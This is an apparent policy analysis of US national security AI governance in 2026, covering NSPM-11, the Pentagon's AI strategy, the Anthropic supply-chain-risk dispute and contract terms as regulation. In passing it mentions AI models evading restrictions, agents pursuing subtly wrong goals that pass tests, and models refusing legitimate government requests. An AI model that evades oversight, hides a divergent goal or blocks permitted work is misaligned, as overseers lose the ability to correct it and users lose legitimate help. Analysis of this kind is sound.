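Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, defended the new strategy by saying that the department "has historically not deployed AI to its full potential", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US forces in the Middle East, told Task & Purpose that his command collected a huge amount of information on terrorism but often left much of it unused because it had too few analysts. On this view, delay can also harm people, such as troops whom a warning in an unread file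 might have saved.

The possible gains are large. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that an Army corps using Maven did targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003. But the corps did this several years ago, before the January memo, so the older policies did not prevent it. A toolkit that teams were free to skip could not have delayed many projects either. Slow contracting, restricted data and repeated security authorisations are more likely causes of delay, and Hegseth's memo addresses them. The charter's two-and-a-half-year delay also supports the complaint about bureaucracy, though that delay was in writing the rules.

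Critics of the new approach fear that human oversight will not keep up with AI. Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Annett and Giordano discuss the spread of commercial language models across the Pentagon's networks in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. In their view, it shifts who holds decision-making authority.

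The memo and the empty posts clearly show that priorities have changed. It is harder to show that the change has made particular systems less safe, because the toolkit was optional and there is no public list of what the Barrier Removal Board has waived. Weaker testing would be the more serious loss. Hegseth named test and evaluation as a source of obstacles, and the Arms Control Association reported that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its operational testing office by two-thirds.

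CDAO's list of results so far mostly covers use and speed. A million GenAI.mil users have entered nearly 40 million prompts, and Swarm Forge took new drone capabilities from development to fielded use in 90 days. If those drones could choose their own targets, officials would have had to complete a senior review within those 90 days, unless an exemption or waiver applied.

The Council on Foreign Relations calls the choice between fast adoption and responsible use a "false dichotomy". That is right for some safeguards, since a test that finds a fault early can save months of repairs, and troops may refuse to use a tool they distrust. Other checks may take weeks and find nothing. To tell the two kinds apart, the Pentagon would need to record how long each check takes and how many faults it finds. Hegseth's memo calls for measuring deployment speed, use and effect on missions, but not errors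 or accidents.

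## What did the June 2026 memorandum change?

NSPM-11 replaced a detailed set of rules with a short statement of policy and a list of assignments. The 2024 Framework lost its force on 5 June 2026, the day President Trump signed the memorandum. Officials had three months to write replacement rules, and by early December there was no public report that they had issued the most important ones.

The memorandum, NSPM-11, applies to the "national security enterprise", meaning the Department of War, the Intelligence Community, and other agencies that use national security systems or have another national security role. Its scope is wider than that of the 2024 Framework, which covered only AI in national security systems. The memorandum left the civilian rules in M-25-21 in place, so AI in an ordinary Pentagon payroll system now falls under both those rules and the memorandum's general policy.

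### The four pillars

The policy has four parts, which the memorandum calls pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability.

On adoption, the memorandum requires agencies to look for missions where AI would help, remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and give staff the most advanced models "without delay". The White House did not define an unnecessary barrier. Duplicate paperwork presumably is one, but an official who wants to deploy quickly could also count a month of testing.

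Adaptation means taking commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers and fitting it to the job. Agencies may build their own if a commercial product would not suit the mission or its security needs, and should share what they make with other agencies where possible. Sharing saves money, but a model that works well in one job may fail in another. For example, an intelligence agency might adapt a model to translate intercepted phone calls, and an army unit might then use it at checkpoints. The unit would need to test it again because the background noise, dialects and consequences of a mistake would differ. The 2024 Framework called for an independent evaluation of each planned deployment where practicable. NSPM-11 requires only that agencies choose AI "optimized for their intended use".

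Assurance covers safety and security. Agencies must ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that no company can disable a system without the government's approval. They must also carry out "rigorous" testing, but NSPM-11 does not require them to finish it before they start using a system. The Framework did require this for high-impact uses.

The accountability pillar bars agencies from developing or using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". Commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance. The White House's fact sheet describes the surveillance ban as protecting the American people, but the memorandum does not limit the ban to Americans. The difference may be small in practice, because US law restricts surveillance of foreigners abroad much less than surveillance of Americans.

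Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls these some of the clearest civil liberties commitments in any US policy document on AI, but points out that no oversight body or reporting requirement backs them up. NSPM-11 does require an agency head who keeps a contract that it would otherwise end to report the exception to two White House advisers within 30 days. It does not require agency heads to report unlawful surveillance they discover, although other intelligence rules may.

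### Reliable, robust, steerable, controllable

NSPM-11 defines the four qualities that AI systems must have. Suppose an air base uses an AI agent to read maintenance reports and order spare parts:

- **Reliability** is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. The agent orders the right parts in a normal week.
- **Robustness** is the ability to maintain "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions. The agent still works acceptably when an attack has destroyed half the reports.
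- **Steerability** is the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues a given set of objectives. If the base tells the agent to keep as many aircraft flying as possible, it does not just try to fill as many orders as possible.
- **Controllability** is the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. Staff can see the orders, notice a strange one and cancel it.

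These are sensible definitions, and steerability covers a problem that ordinary software testing can miss. An agent might order the right parts throughout a test while pursuing a slightly wrong goal, and the error would show only when circumstances changed. But the memorandum sets no thresholds, so "a level of performance" could be a low one. The definition of steerability also does not specify who chooses the objectives.

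The four definitions overlap with the Pentagon's five ethical principles from 2020. Reliability has a direct counterpart, and controllability resembles the "governable" principle, though that principle expressly requires a way to switch a system off. Nothing in them corresponds to the "equitable" principle, which calls for steps to reduce unintended bias. The accountability pillar mentions only ideological bias, so the general testing requirement would have to catch an image-recognition system that makes more mistakes in one region than another.

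The memorandum also defines "AI incident response", which covers preparing for, detecting and recovering from malfunctions, attacks and data leaks, but the public text never uses the term again. The classified annex may use it, or it may be left over from an earlier draft. The published memorandum doesn't order anyone to set up such a response, whereas the 2024 Framework required agencies to have procedures for reporting and investigating misuse.

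### What happened to the 2024 rules

The table compares the public text of NSPM-11 with the main rules in the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*. "General legal duty" means agencies must obey the law but no longer have a specific rule about AI. "Later guidance" means the matter depends on the governance policy NSPM-11 ordered for national security systems.

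| 2024 rule | Under NSPM-11 | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| No tracking people solely for exercising their rights | General legal duty | Surveillance must be lawful and authorized |
| No unlawful suppression of free speech or the right to a lawyer | Partly kept | Bans censoring free speech; does not mention lawyers |
| No unlawful disadvantage for ethnicity, sex, religion or similar traits | General legal duty | Constitutional protections still apply |
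| No inferring emotions without a lawful and justified reason | Dropped | No equivalent |
| No inferring religion, politics or similar traits from biometrics alone | Dropped | Privacy law still applies |
| No casualty estimates without rigorous testing and trained oversight | Partly kept | General duty to test; no rule on who oversees the estimates |
| No final decisions by AI on immigration status | Dropped | Immigration law still applies |
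| No intelligence reports based only on AI without a warning | Dropped | Intelligence Community Directive 505 has a similar rule |
| No removing the human from critical steps in nuclear decisions | Dropped | No mention of nuclear weapons |
| Impact assessments | Later guidance | M-25-21 requires them for high-impact civilian uses |
| Waivers of safeguards | Later guidance | The only waivers in NSPM-11 concern contracts |
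| Inventories of high-impact uses | Later guidance | The policy must include "reporting requirements" |
| Public reports | Later guidance | No stated duty to publish anything |

The June 2026 memorandum keeps none of the nine prohibitions in their 2024 wording. A dropped rule may still exist in a statute, a departmental directive or the classified annex, so its absence from the memorandum does not mean agencies may do what it banned.

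The loss is smallest for the bans that covered only "unlawful" conduct, since that conduct is still unlawful. The new ban on censorship is broader in one way than the old one, because it omits the word "unlawfully". The loss is larger where the Framework went further than the law. For example, a general duty to obey the law would not stop an agency from sending out an unlabelled report written entirely by AI, unless some other rule forbade it.

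The general duty has also changed. The Framework directed agencies to follow domestic and international law and a 2023 political declaration on responsible military use of AI. NSPM-11 refers to "applicable laws", which may include treaties, but does not mention international law, the declaration, or human rights. NSM-25 had directed the government to protect human rights, according to the text the White House published in 2024.

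Under NSPM-11, an agency whose software flags travellers as security threats, as in the earlier example, must still test the software and obey the law. But the memorandum doesn't require the agency to write an assessment or tell the national security adviser that the system exists. A careful agency would probably still find that nearly all the flags were wrong, but a careless one would be less likely to have to check, unless Directive 505 still required it to.

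### Tasks and deadlines

President Trump gave officials 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to complete four tasks:

- a governance policy for AI in national security systems, from the Committee on National Security Systems and OMB
- an update to Directive 3000.09, from the Secretary of War
- a classified annex
- a roadmap for access to computing.

Seven more were due within 120 days, by 3 October:

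- updated purchasing procedures, so that agencies can quickly start using new models from several vendors
- partnerships with willing companies to protect their most advanced AI, including from "distillation" attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers
- exchanges through which agencies can share data and models across separate secure networks
- first steps towards a reserve of outside AI experts whom the government can call on
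- a training curriculum on AI for national security staff
- a joint strategy for managing AI risks, with baseline security practices
- standard methods for testing and evaluating AI, from the NSA's director and the Director of National Intelligence.

By early December there was no public report that officials had issued the governance policy or the update to Directive 3000.09. It is unclear whether they completed the other nine tasks. Several could be finished without the public knowing, because the annex is secret and the risk strategy and testing methods go to White House officials for review before any publication. Other tasks require little. For instance, the Office of Personnel Management only had to "initiate efforts" to establish the expert reserve, which a planning meeting might satisfy. According to Small Wars Journal, the reserve itself will probably be hard to build, because security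 clearances take time, experts may have conflicts over intellectual property, and private companies pay more.

The only public description of NSPM-11's classified annex is that it will "address sensitive national security issues", and the memorandum doesn't name an official to write it. NSM-25 also had a classified annex, but it came with a detailed public framework, so outsiders could read most of the rules on rights and safety. Because NSPM-11's public text contains so few rules, its annex may contain a larger share of the rules agencies have to follow. The public would not know if the annex restored a prohibition or authorized a use that the earlier framework had banned.

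### The missing governance policy

The governance policy matters most because it is the only item on the list that could replace the whole 2024 Framework. It must cover the use of AI in national security systems, set requirements for implementation and reporting, and "maximize consistency" with civilian rules such as M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate".

A policy that followed M-25-21 closely would bring back most of the lost safeguards, including impact assessments, testing before deployment, monitoring and formal waivers. It could be stricter than the Framework, because agencies would have to stop using high-impact AI that failed to comply. If it also kept M-25-21's entry on attacks that could seriously injure people, it could cover software that picks targets overseas.

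But M-25-21 has no equivalent of the Framework's nine prohibitions, so copying it would not restore them. The words "to the extent appropriate" also allow anything considered unsuitable for secret work to be left out, most likely public inventories and appeals. The memorandum does not specify who should receive the reports, so they might stay inside each agency.

The Committee on National Security Systems is an unusual choice for this job because it mainly handles cybersecurity. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*, the next in the series, sets out how the committee works and makes the NSA's director the "National Manager" for national security systems. Norris's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* reports that the memorandum gives the committee more central authority and tells officials to cut duplicate and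 outdated policies. The committee's experience should help with stolen models and tampered data. The committee is less obviously suited to deciding when an accurate, well-secured system treats people unfairly, and OMB's work on M-25-21 would be useful for that.

The delay also holds up revisions to agencies' own AI policies, because NSPM-11 directs agencies to make them after officials issue the new guidance and sets no separate deadline. An agency can therefore keep its old policy until the government-wide one appears. This could help preserve some safeguards, such as those in Directive 505, but it also leaves staff unsure whether a rule based on the rescinded Framework still binds them. An agency that never wrote its own policy has only the four pillars, ordinary law, and whatever its contracts require.

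### How big was the change?

Some experts say NSPM-11 removes guardrails, others that it mostly continues earlier policy, and others that it moves towards caution. They disagree partly because they compare it with different things.

EPIC compared the memorandum with the 2024 Framework and concluded that the administration had removed protections without replacing them. The public text supports this. EPIC did not discuss the governance policy that NSPM-11 ordered, which was the obvious candidate for a replacement. But there is no sign of that policy three months after its deadline, so the criticism has held up well. EPIC went too far in saying that most of the memorandum works against protecting rights, because much of it concerns purchasing, computing, security and training, which can be done with or without respect for rights.

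EPIC also objected to the memorandum's references to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because noncitizens in the United States have constitutional and privacy rights too. A president cannot remove those rights with a memorandum, and the same passage also refers to the Constitution's protections without limiting them to citizens. But an analyst who relied on the phrase "American citizens" might wrongly think that a permanent resident's data needed no protection.

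Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who saw more continuity than change, based that view on the memorandum's policy aims. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a Council on Foreign Relations piece in which he and Nguyen give separate assessments, Horowitz argues that experts in both parties have for years supported holding human commanders responsible for AI, and that an update to Directive 3000.09 was already expected. He is right about the aims, since both presidents wanted agencies to adopt frontier models quickly, test them and keep humans accountable. The procedures changed much more. Officials who had to follow the Framework's checklist in May had no government-wide checklist in July. Horowitz's description will fit better if the governance policy eventually copies M-25-21.

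*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) compares NSPM-11 with President Trump's earlier policies. In January 2025 the president ordered officials to end Biden-era measures on advanced AI, and that July the administration's AI Action Plan called for dismantling unnecessary regulation. Klare sees the memorandum's testing requirement and surveillance ban as a change of direction. He attributes the change to evidence of AI models evading their restrictions, the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use.

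Klare's argument has some merit. Calling for "rigorous" testing differs from Defense Secretary Hegseth's January instruction to treat slowness as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". But such safeguards were not new to the administration, which had already required testing and impact assessments for civilian agencies in April 2025. More importantly, NSM-25 was still formally in force until the day the memorandum was signed, so for national security agencies the memorandum removed more written restrictions than it added. Klare's case is stronger for the executive order of 2 June, which set up voluntary government reviews of frontier models before their release.

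The Biden administration sent frontier models to NIST, a civilian body, for voluntary tests. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, argues that NSPM-11 brings testing inside the national security agencies and makes it a condition of contracts. The memorandum does give the NSA's director a leading role in writing test methods, and it calls for an AI test range. This could produce better tests for secret missions, which a civilian laboratory may not be able to simulate.

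The contrast is less sharp than Nguyen suggests, because the Framework already told agencies to test their own high-impact systems. NIST's tests had a different purpose, to find dangerous abilities in a model before its public release. The new standard in NSPM-11 also requires less than Nguyen says. It doesn't specify when testing must happen, while Nguyen says it must come before deployment. It requires "corrective action", but Nguyen says agencies must be able to shut down a system that goes wrong. It also doesn't mention independent evaluation, which Nguyen describes as part of the plan. The governance policy or the new test methods could add all three.

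Nguyen also notes that the memorandum does not settle whether the AI company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what is lawful. This matters more now that a general duty to obey the law has replaced several specific bans. If an agency wants to use AI to search commercial location data, its own lawyers will usually decide whether the search is legal, and secrecy makes it hard for anyone else to challenge their answer. Nguyen wants Congress to set the limits.

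Horowitz worries mainly about implementation. A system that relies on the chain of command works only if the people at the top accept limits on their own power, and Horowitz argues that this White House has spent its term acting as if executive power had no limits. The memorandum offers no remedy, since nobody in the chain of command can discipline the president.

The missed deadlines are weaker evidence of bad faith. Government policies are often late, and 90 days was short for either document. Understaffing may be as big an obstacle as unwillingness. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to GAO, and a new policy might require officials to review many of them. In October GAO was still urging CDAO to address the staff shortage in its responsible AI work and to decide how often its forum on the subject should meet.

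## Can contract terms do the work of regulation?

Until the overdue governance policy appears, the most specific limits on an agency's use of a commercial AI model may be in its contract with the vendor. A contract can forbid things that the law allows, but the agency and the vendor can drop a term without telling anyone.

In early 2026 the Pentagon tried to remove the last two limits that the AI company Anthropic had placed on military use of its model, Claude. The dispute led to two lawsuits with conflicting rulings and probably explains why NSPM-11 contains two rules aimed at AI vendors.

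### How a contract limits use

A usage policy is a company's own terms on what customers may do with its models. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. By January 2026, the Pentagon policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

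Companies and agencies can also use other tools to limit or widen what a model does:

| Tool | What it does | Who can enforce it | Can the public read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Lists forbidden uses | The vendor, by objecting, suing or ending the contract | Usually the commercial version, but not always a military one |
| Negotiated exception | Allows one customer a use that the policy forbids | Either party | Rarely |
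| Safeguards in the model | Make the model refuse some requests | The vendor, through training | Partly, if the vendor describes its training |
| Audit right | Lets one party inspect the other's records or product | The party that holds it | Rarely, and the results even less often |
| Termination | Ends the contract | Either party, as far as the terms allow | Only if someone announces it or sues |

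Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its usage policy at the Pentagon. After delivering a model, it could not see what staff asked, change the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the tool could not block anything. If a unit had used Claude for mass surveillance, the company would probably have found out only if someone told it. Ending the contract would not have shut the model down.

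Safeguards built into a model work even when nobody checks how the customer uses it, but they can also block legitimate requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Anthropic then worked with the government to adapt the model to the agency's work.

The Pentagon could check on Anthropic much more easily. The Pentagon and the cloud companies that hosted Claude tested each new version before approving it for use, and Anthropic did not run or supervise the tests.

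Outsiders know much of this only because Anthropic sued. The government filed its record of the decision, including months of emails and draft contract terms, in open court.

### What "any lawful use" changes

Under an "any lawful use" term, a vendor accepts every government use of its model that the law permits. That can include uses barred by Anthropic's two limits. Directive 3000.09 lets the Pentagon field a weapon that chooses its own targets if senior officials approve it, so a drone that used Claude to choose and attack targets could be lawful and still break Anthropic's usage policy. Government lawyers might also conclude that an agency could legally buy the location records of millions of Americans and have AI build profiles from them. The "any lawful use" term would then allow this, but Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance presumably would not.

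The term leaves the limits to statutes and to internal rules, which officials can change. It doesn't authorise anything illegal, but unless the contract fixes the rules as they stood at signing, the vendor also accepts uses that become lawful later.

### From supplier to "supply chain risk"

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 CDAO awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The two limits were in force throughout. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, found that the Pentagon had not treated the limits as a security risk.

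That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon insisted on being allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft terms with Under Secretary Emil Michael. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth extended the demand to every Pentagon contract for AI services in his AI strategy.

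Both sides argued their positions in public. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive's undisputed account, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable". He still gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a company from contracts for sensitive systems. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. These threats treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

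Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told all companies that do business with the military to end "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Some agencies blocked access to Claude the same day.

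The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. The San Francisco case also covered the president's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The other went straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, because Congress requires challenges under the second statute to be filed there.

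| | San Francisco district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Whose sabotage the statute covers | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
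| Notice and a chance to respond | The government should have given them first | The Pentagon gave them soon enough afterwards |
| Result | Strikes down the designation and blocks both bans | Leaves the other designation in place |

The wording of the statutes explains part of the disagreement. Judge Lin held that a vendor does not become a potential adversary by stubbornly insisting on contract terms. The statute before the D.C. Circuit covers a wider group and also mentions anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a system. But Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

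The courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive, a disagreement that the wording of the statutes cannot explain. Michael's memo gives each side some support, because it cites both Anthropic's insistence on limits beyond those set by law and the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's supply chain risk designation while it considered the case. It weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MLex reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that the Pentagon later reaffirmed the designation.

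On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing among other things that an American company had received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. By early December there was no public report of a decision.

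For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its supply chain as a supplier or subcontractor. The government cannot enforce the president's wider ban or Hegseth's order to contractors, and its lawyers conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order. They had also told the San Francisco court that, under the designation at issue there, contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Contractors could even use it, under a general licence, to write software for the Pentagon's national security systems, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

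### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon argues that commanders who answer to an elected president should decide how to fight within the law, and that a company should have no veto over those decisions. If one vendor can forbid a lawful operation, others can forbid different ones, and a headquarters using several models would have to plan around every vendor's rules.

Exceptions don't necessarily solve this. Michael said Anthropic proposed in December that the Pentagon call the company in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. A commander facing incoming missiles may not have time for a phone call, and the company would be making a military decision with much less information.

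Even a narrow limit can cause doubt about where it applies. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) refers to a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation already under way. The judges accepted that the dispute had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

The Pentagon also worried about what Anthropic might build into the model. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a set of principles such as balancing helpfulness against harm, and the company's restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. A military customer cannot read a model's values the way it can read a contract. Testing helps, but a rare refusal might first appear in combat. The majority called "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" a sobering prospect, Reuters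 reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

One view is that trust in the vendor is part of what the Pentagon is buying. At the May hearing, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor might be reason enough to exclude it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor supplying something missions depend on while keeping control over its lawful military uses.

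### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly technical. It had trained and tested Claude, and it did not think the model could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. Refusing to certify a product for a use it can't handle does not amount to taking control of military decisions.

Amodei argued that AI makes possible surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". A model can work through records on millions of people, far more than an analyst could study. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

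Anthropic said it had never objected to a particular military operation, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. According to Judge Lin, the dispute over an overseas operation began when an unnamed Anthropic executive made a comment to a software vendor. Michael did not identify any attempt by Anthropic to stop the operation. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the operation.

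Anthropic also had a strong answer to the charge that it might sabotage Claude. In March Michael claimed that the company might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later, after Anthropic described how its models work on military systems, he dropped that claim and focused on the risk that the company would tamper with future versions. The government eventually conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

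The government's own conduct also cast doubt on the danger. After the designation, it kept negotiating, and that spring discussed working with Anthropic on the company's Mythos model. Judge Lin found no sign that the Pentagon had seriously considered less drastic measures, as the statute required.

The Pentagon has the better argument about choosing its suppliers, but its case for treating Anthropic as a potential saboteur is weaker. Its worry about hidden behaviour is reasonable but applies to every frontier model, so it supports better testing of all of them. Anthropic's argument about reliability is strong now but will weaken if models improve. Its argument about surveillance is a case for new legislation, because a company's refusal to take part in surveillance does not make it illegal.

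Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not make the two limits binding on the Pentagon again. Judge Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its AI vendor, so it can use another company's model for the same purpose. Neither court was deciding whether mass surveillance with AI or lethal autonomous warfare is lawful.

### What other companies accepted

At the February meeting, Hegseth said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The two had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. His opinion is weak evidence of how well OpenAI's safeguards work, because he was an angry competitor.

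The eight companies that reached agreements for classified networks in May presumably accepted some form of "any lawful use", since Hegseth had ordered the term into the department's AI contracts. But contracts announced in similar terms can differ in important ways. If a company's limit only repeats existing law, it adds little to "any lawful use". A limit gives more protection if it forbids something lawful, stays in force when Pentagon policy changes, and lets the company check compliance. Outsiders would need the full contract, including any later amendments, to tell which kind of limit a company has.

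### NSPM-11's rules for vendors

President Trump signed the memorandum NSPM-11, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (The White House, 2026), while both cases were pending. Klare reads it as an attempt to prevent other companies from following Anthropic's example, but it doesn't mention Anthropic or use the words "any lawful use".

Section 2(c) requires national security agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on. They must also ensure that no company can make material changes to such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The wording about approval may apply only to changes, so it is unclear whether a company could include an off switch even if the government approved it.

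The rule covers what a vendor can do as well as what it promises. It would have changed little for Claude on the Pentagon's systems, since Anthropic already could not access the model there. It matters more where a vendor runs a model on its own servers and can update or withdraw it at any time.

The rule has a good safety reason, because an unannounced update could make the Army's tests of a model useless. But it could also stop a vendor from withdrawing a faulty product. If a company discovered that its model sometimes confused two sets of coordinates, it could warn the Army and offer a replacement, but the Army could keep using the faulty version. NSPM-11 leaves that decision with the customer, whereas many civilian regulators can order a recall.

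The memorandum also doesn't explain how the rule applies to refusals that a company trains into its model. A refusal could count as preventing use, even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. Or the government's testing and approval of the model could count as accepting the refusals. Pentagon lawyers and vendors will probably have to settle this in individual contracts.

Section 3(b) requires agencies to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The requirement also covers those companies' work as subcontractors. Agencies can terminate for default, meaning the vendor broke the contract, or for convenience, meaning the government no longer wants it.

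An agency head can make exceptions of up to a year for relationships that national security requires, for reasons such as urgent operations, testing or sharing threat intelligence. The exceptions need extra oversight and measures to reduce the risks. The memorandum requires the exceptions to be reported to the White House, but not to Congress or the public.

It isn't clear what would trigger a termination. The memorandum does not specify how many incidents make a pattern, or whether refusing a term in negotiations counts as an incident. Most of its policies are instructions to agencies, which makes it hard to tell when a company has acted against them. The policies include the ban on unlawful surveillance, so in principle an agency might have to drop a vendor that repeatedly helped with such surveillance. But the agency that ordered the surveillance would decide whether to end the contract.

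These rules reverse the direction of control. Anthropic's usage policy limited what the government could do with the company's product, whereas NSPM-11 limits what suppliers can do to a product they have delivered and lets the government punish those that resist. Nguyen sees this as a way for the government to gain leverage over technology it cannot build, by combining large contracts and joint security work with the threat of termination. Buying from several rivals also reduces its dependence on any one of them. Horowitz asks how the country benefits from losing access to one of the leading AI companies, a loss that the waivers could reduce.

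### Procurement as regulation

Governments can use their purchases to set rules for an industry. This works best for things the buyer wants anyway, such as reliable and secure products, and much less well for limits on the buyer.

The main advantage of contract terms is speed. Hegseth changed the Pentagon's standard terms for AI with one memo, and officials could use the same method to require safety tests, protection against model theft or prompt reports of failures. Such terms can also cover how a model is developed, which most rules on agency use do not. But checking compliance can still be slow, as it was in Anthropic's case, where vetting took 18 months.

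Contracts also give the government a lot of leverage. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures against it could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, while the largest penalty for failing to report an incident under New York's RAISE Act is $3 million. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, so the pressure spread beyond the military market.

A developer can avoid contract terms by not selling to the government, directly or through a contractor. A developer that does sell to the government may apply the terms only to a special government version. Anthropic, for example, had separate models for national security customers, called Claude Gov. A safeguard required for those models would not automatically protect people who use the commercial version.

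Protection also varies from one contract to the next. One agency might require independent testing while another buys the same model without it. A standard clause could fix that, but standard clauses can also remove limits across many contracts, as "any lawful use" does.

Contractual limits are fragile because they are negotiated privately. Anthropic had agreed to give up most of its military restrictions before the dispute became public. If it had also dropped the last two, the public might never have learned that the limits existed. A company can drop its limits for commercial reasons, and the people affected usually have no right to be consulted or to enforce the old terms.

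Officials can also discourage criticism if they use procurement power without fair procedures. Trade associations told the San Francisco court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people who work on AI warned that the government's actions would discourage debate about the technology's risks. A vendor that discovers a safety problem in a military system may be the only outsider who knows about it, and it has a strong reason to stay quiet if it could lose its government business by speaking up.

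## What has Congress put into law?

Contracts can lapse and a president can easily rescind a framework, so a lasting limit on military AI has to come from Congress. In its last three annual defence acts, Congress mostly required the Pentagon to report to it and write its own policies. It has not enacted a general rule on what military AI may do. A Senate committee proposed one in June 2026, but by early December there was no public report that it had become law.

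### Why a provision in the defence act lasts

The NDAA authorises defence spending, while separate acts provide the money. *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), calls the bill one of the few that Congress has to pass every year. This helps small provisions become law, because a president who dislikes one paragraph about AI can block it only by vetoing the whole bill, including the troops' pay rise.

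The same features make a provision hard to remove. The act for fiscal year 2019 effectively banned the government from using equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. That ban has remained in force through two changes of president, whereas NSM-25 did not last through one.

But Congress gave several of its AI provisions end dates, and it can repeal any of the provisions in the next year's defence act. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the U.S. Senate's version of the fiscal 2027 act, has a section headed "Repeals of existing reporting requirements". Presidents also often sign defence acts with a statement that they will not follow provisions they consider unconstitutional.

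### What the three acts require

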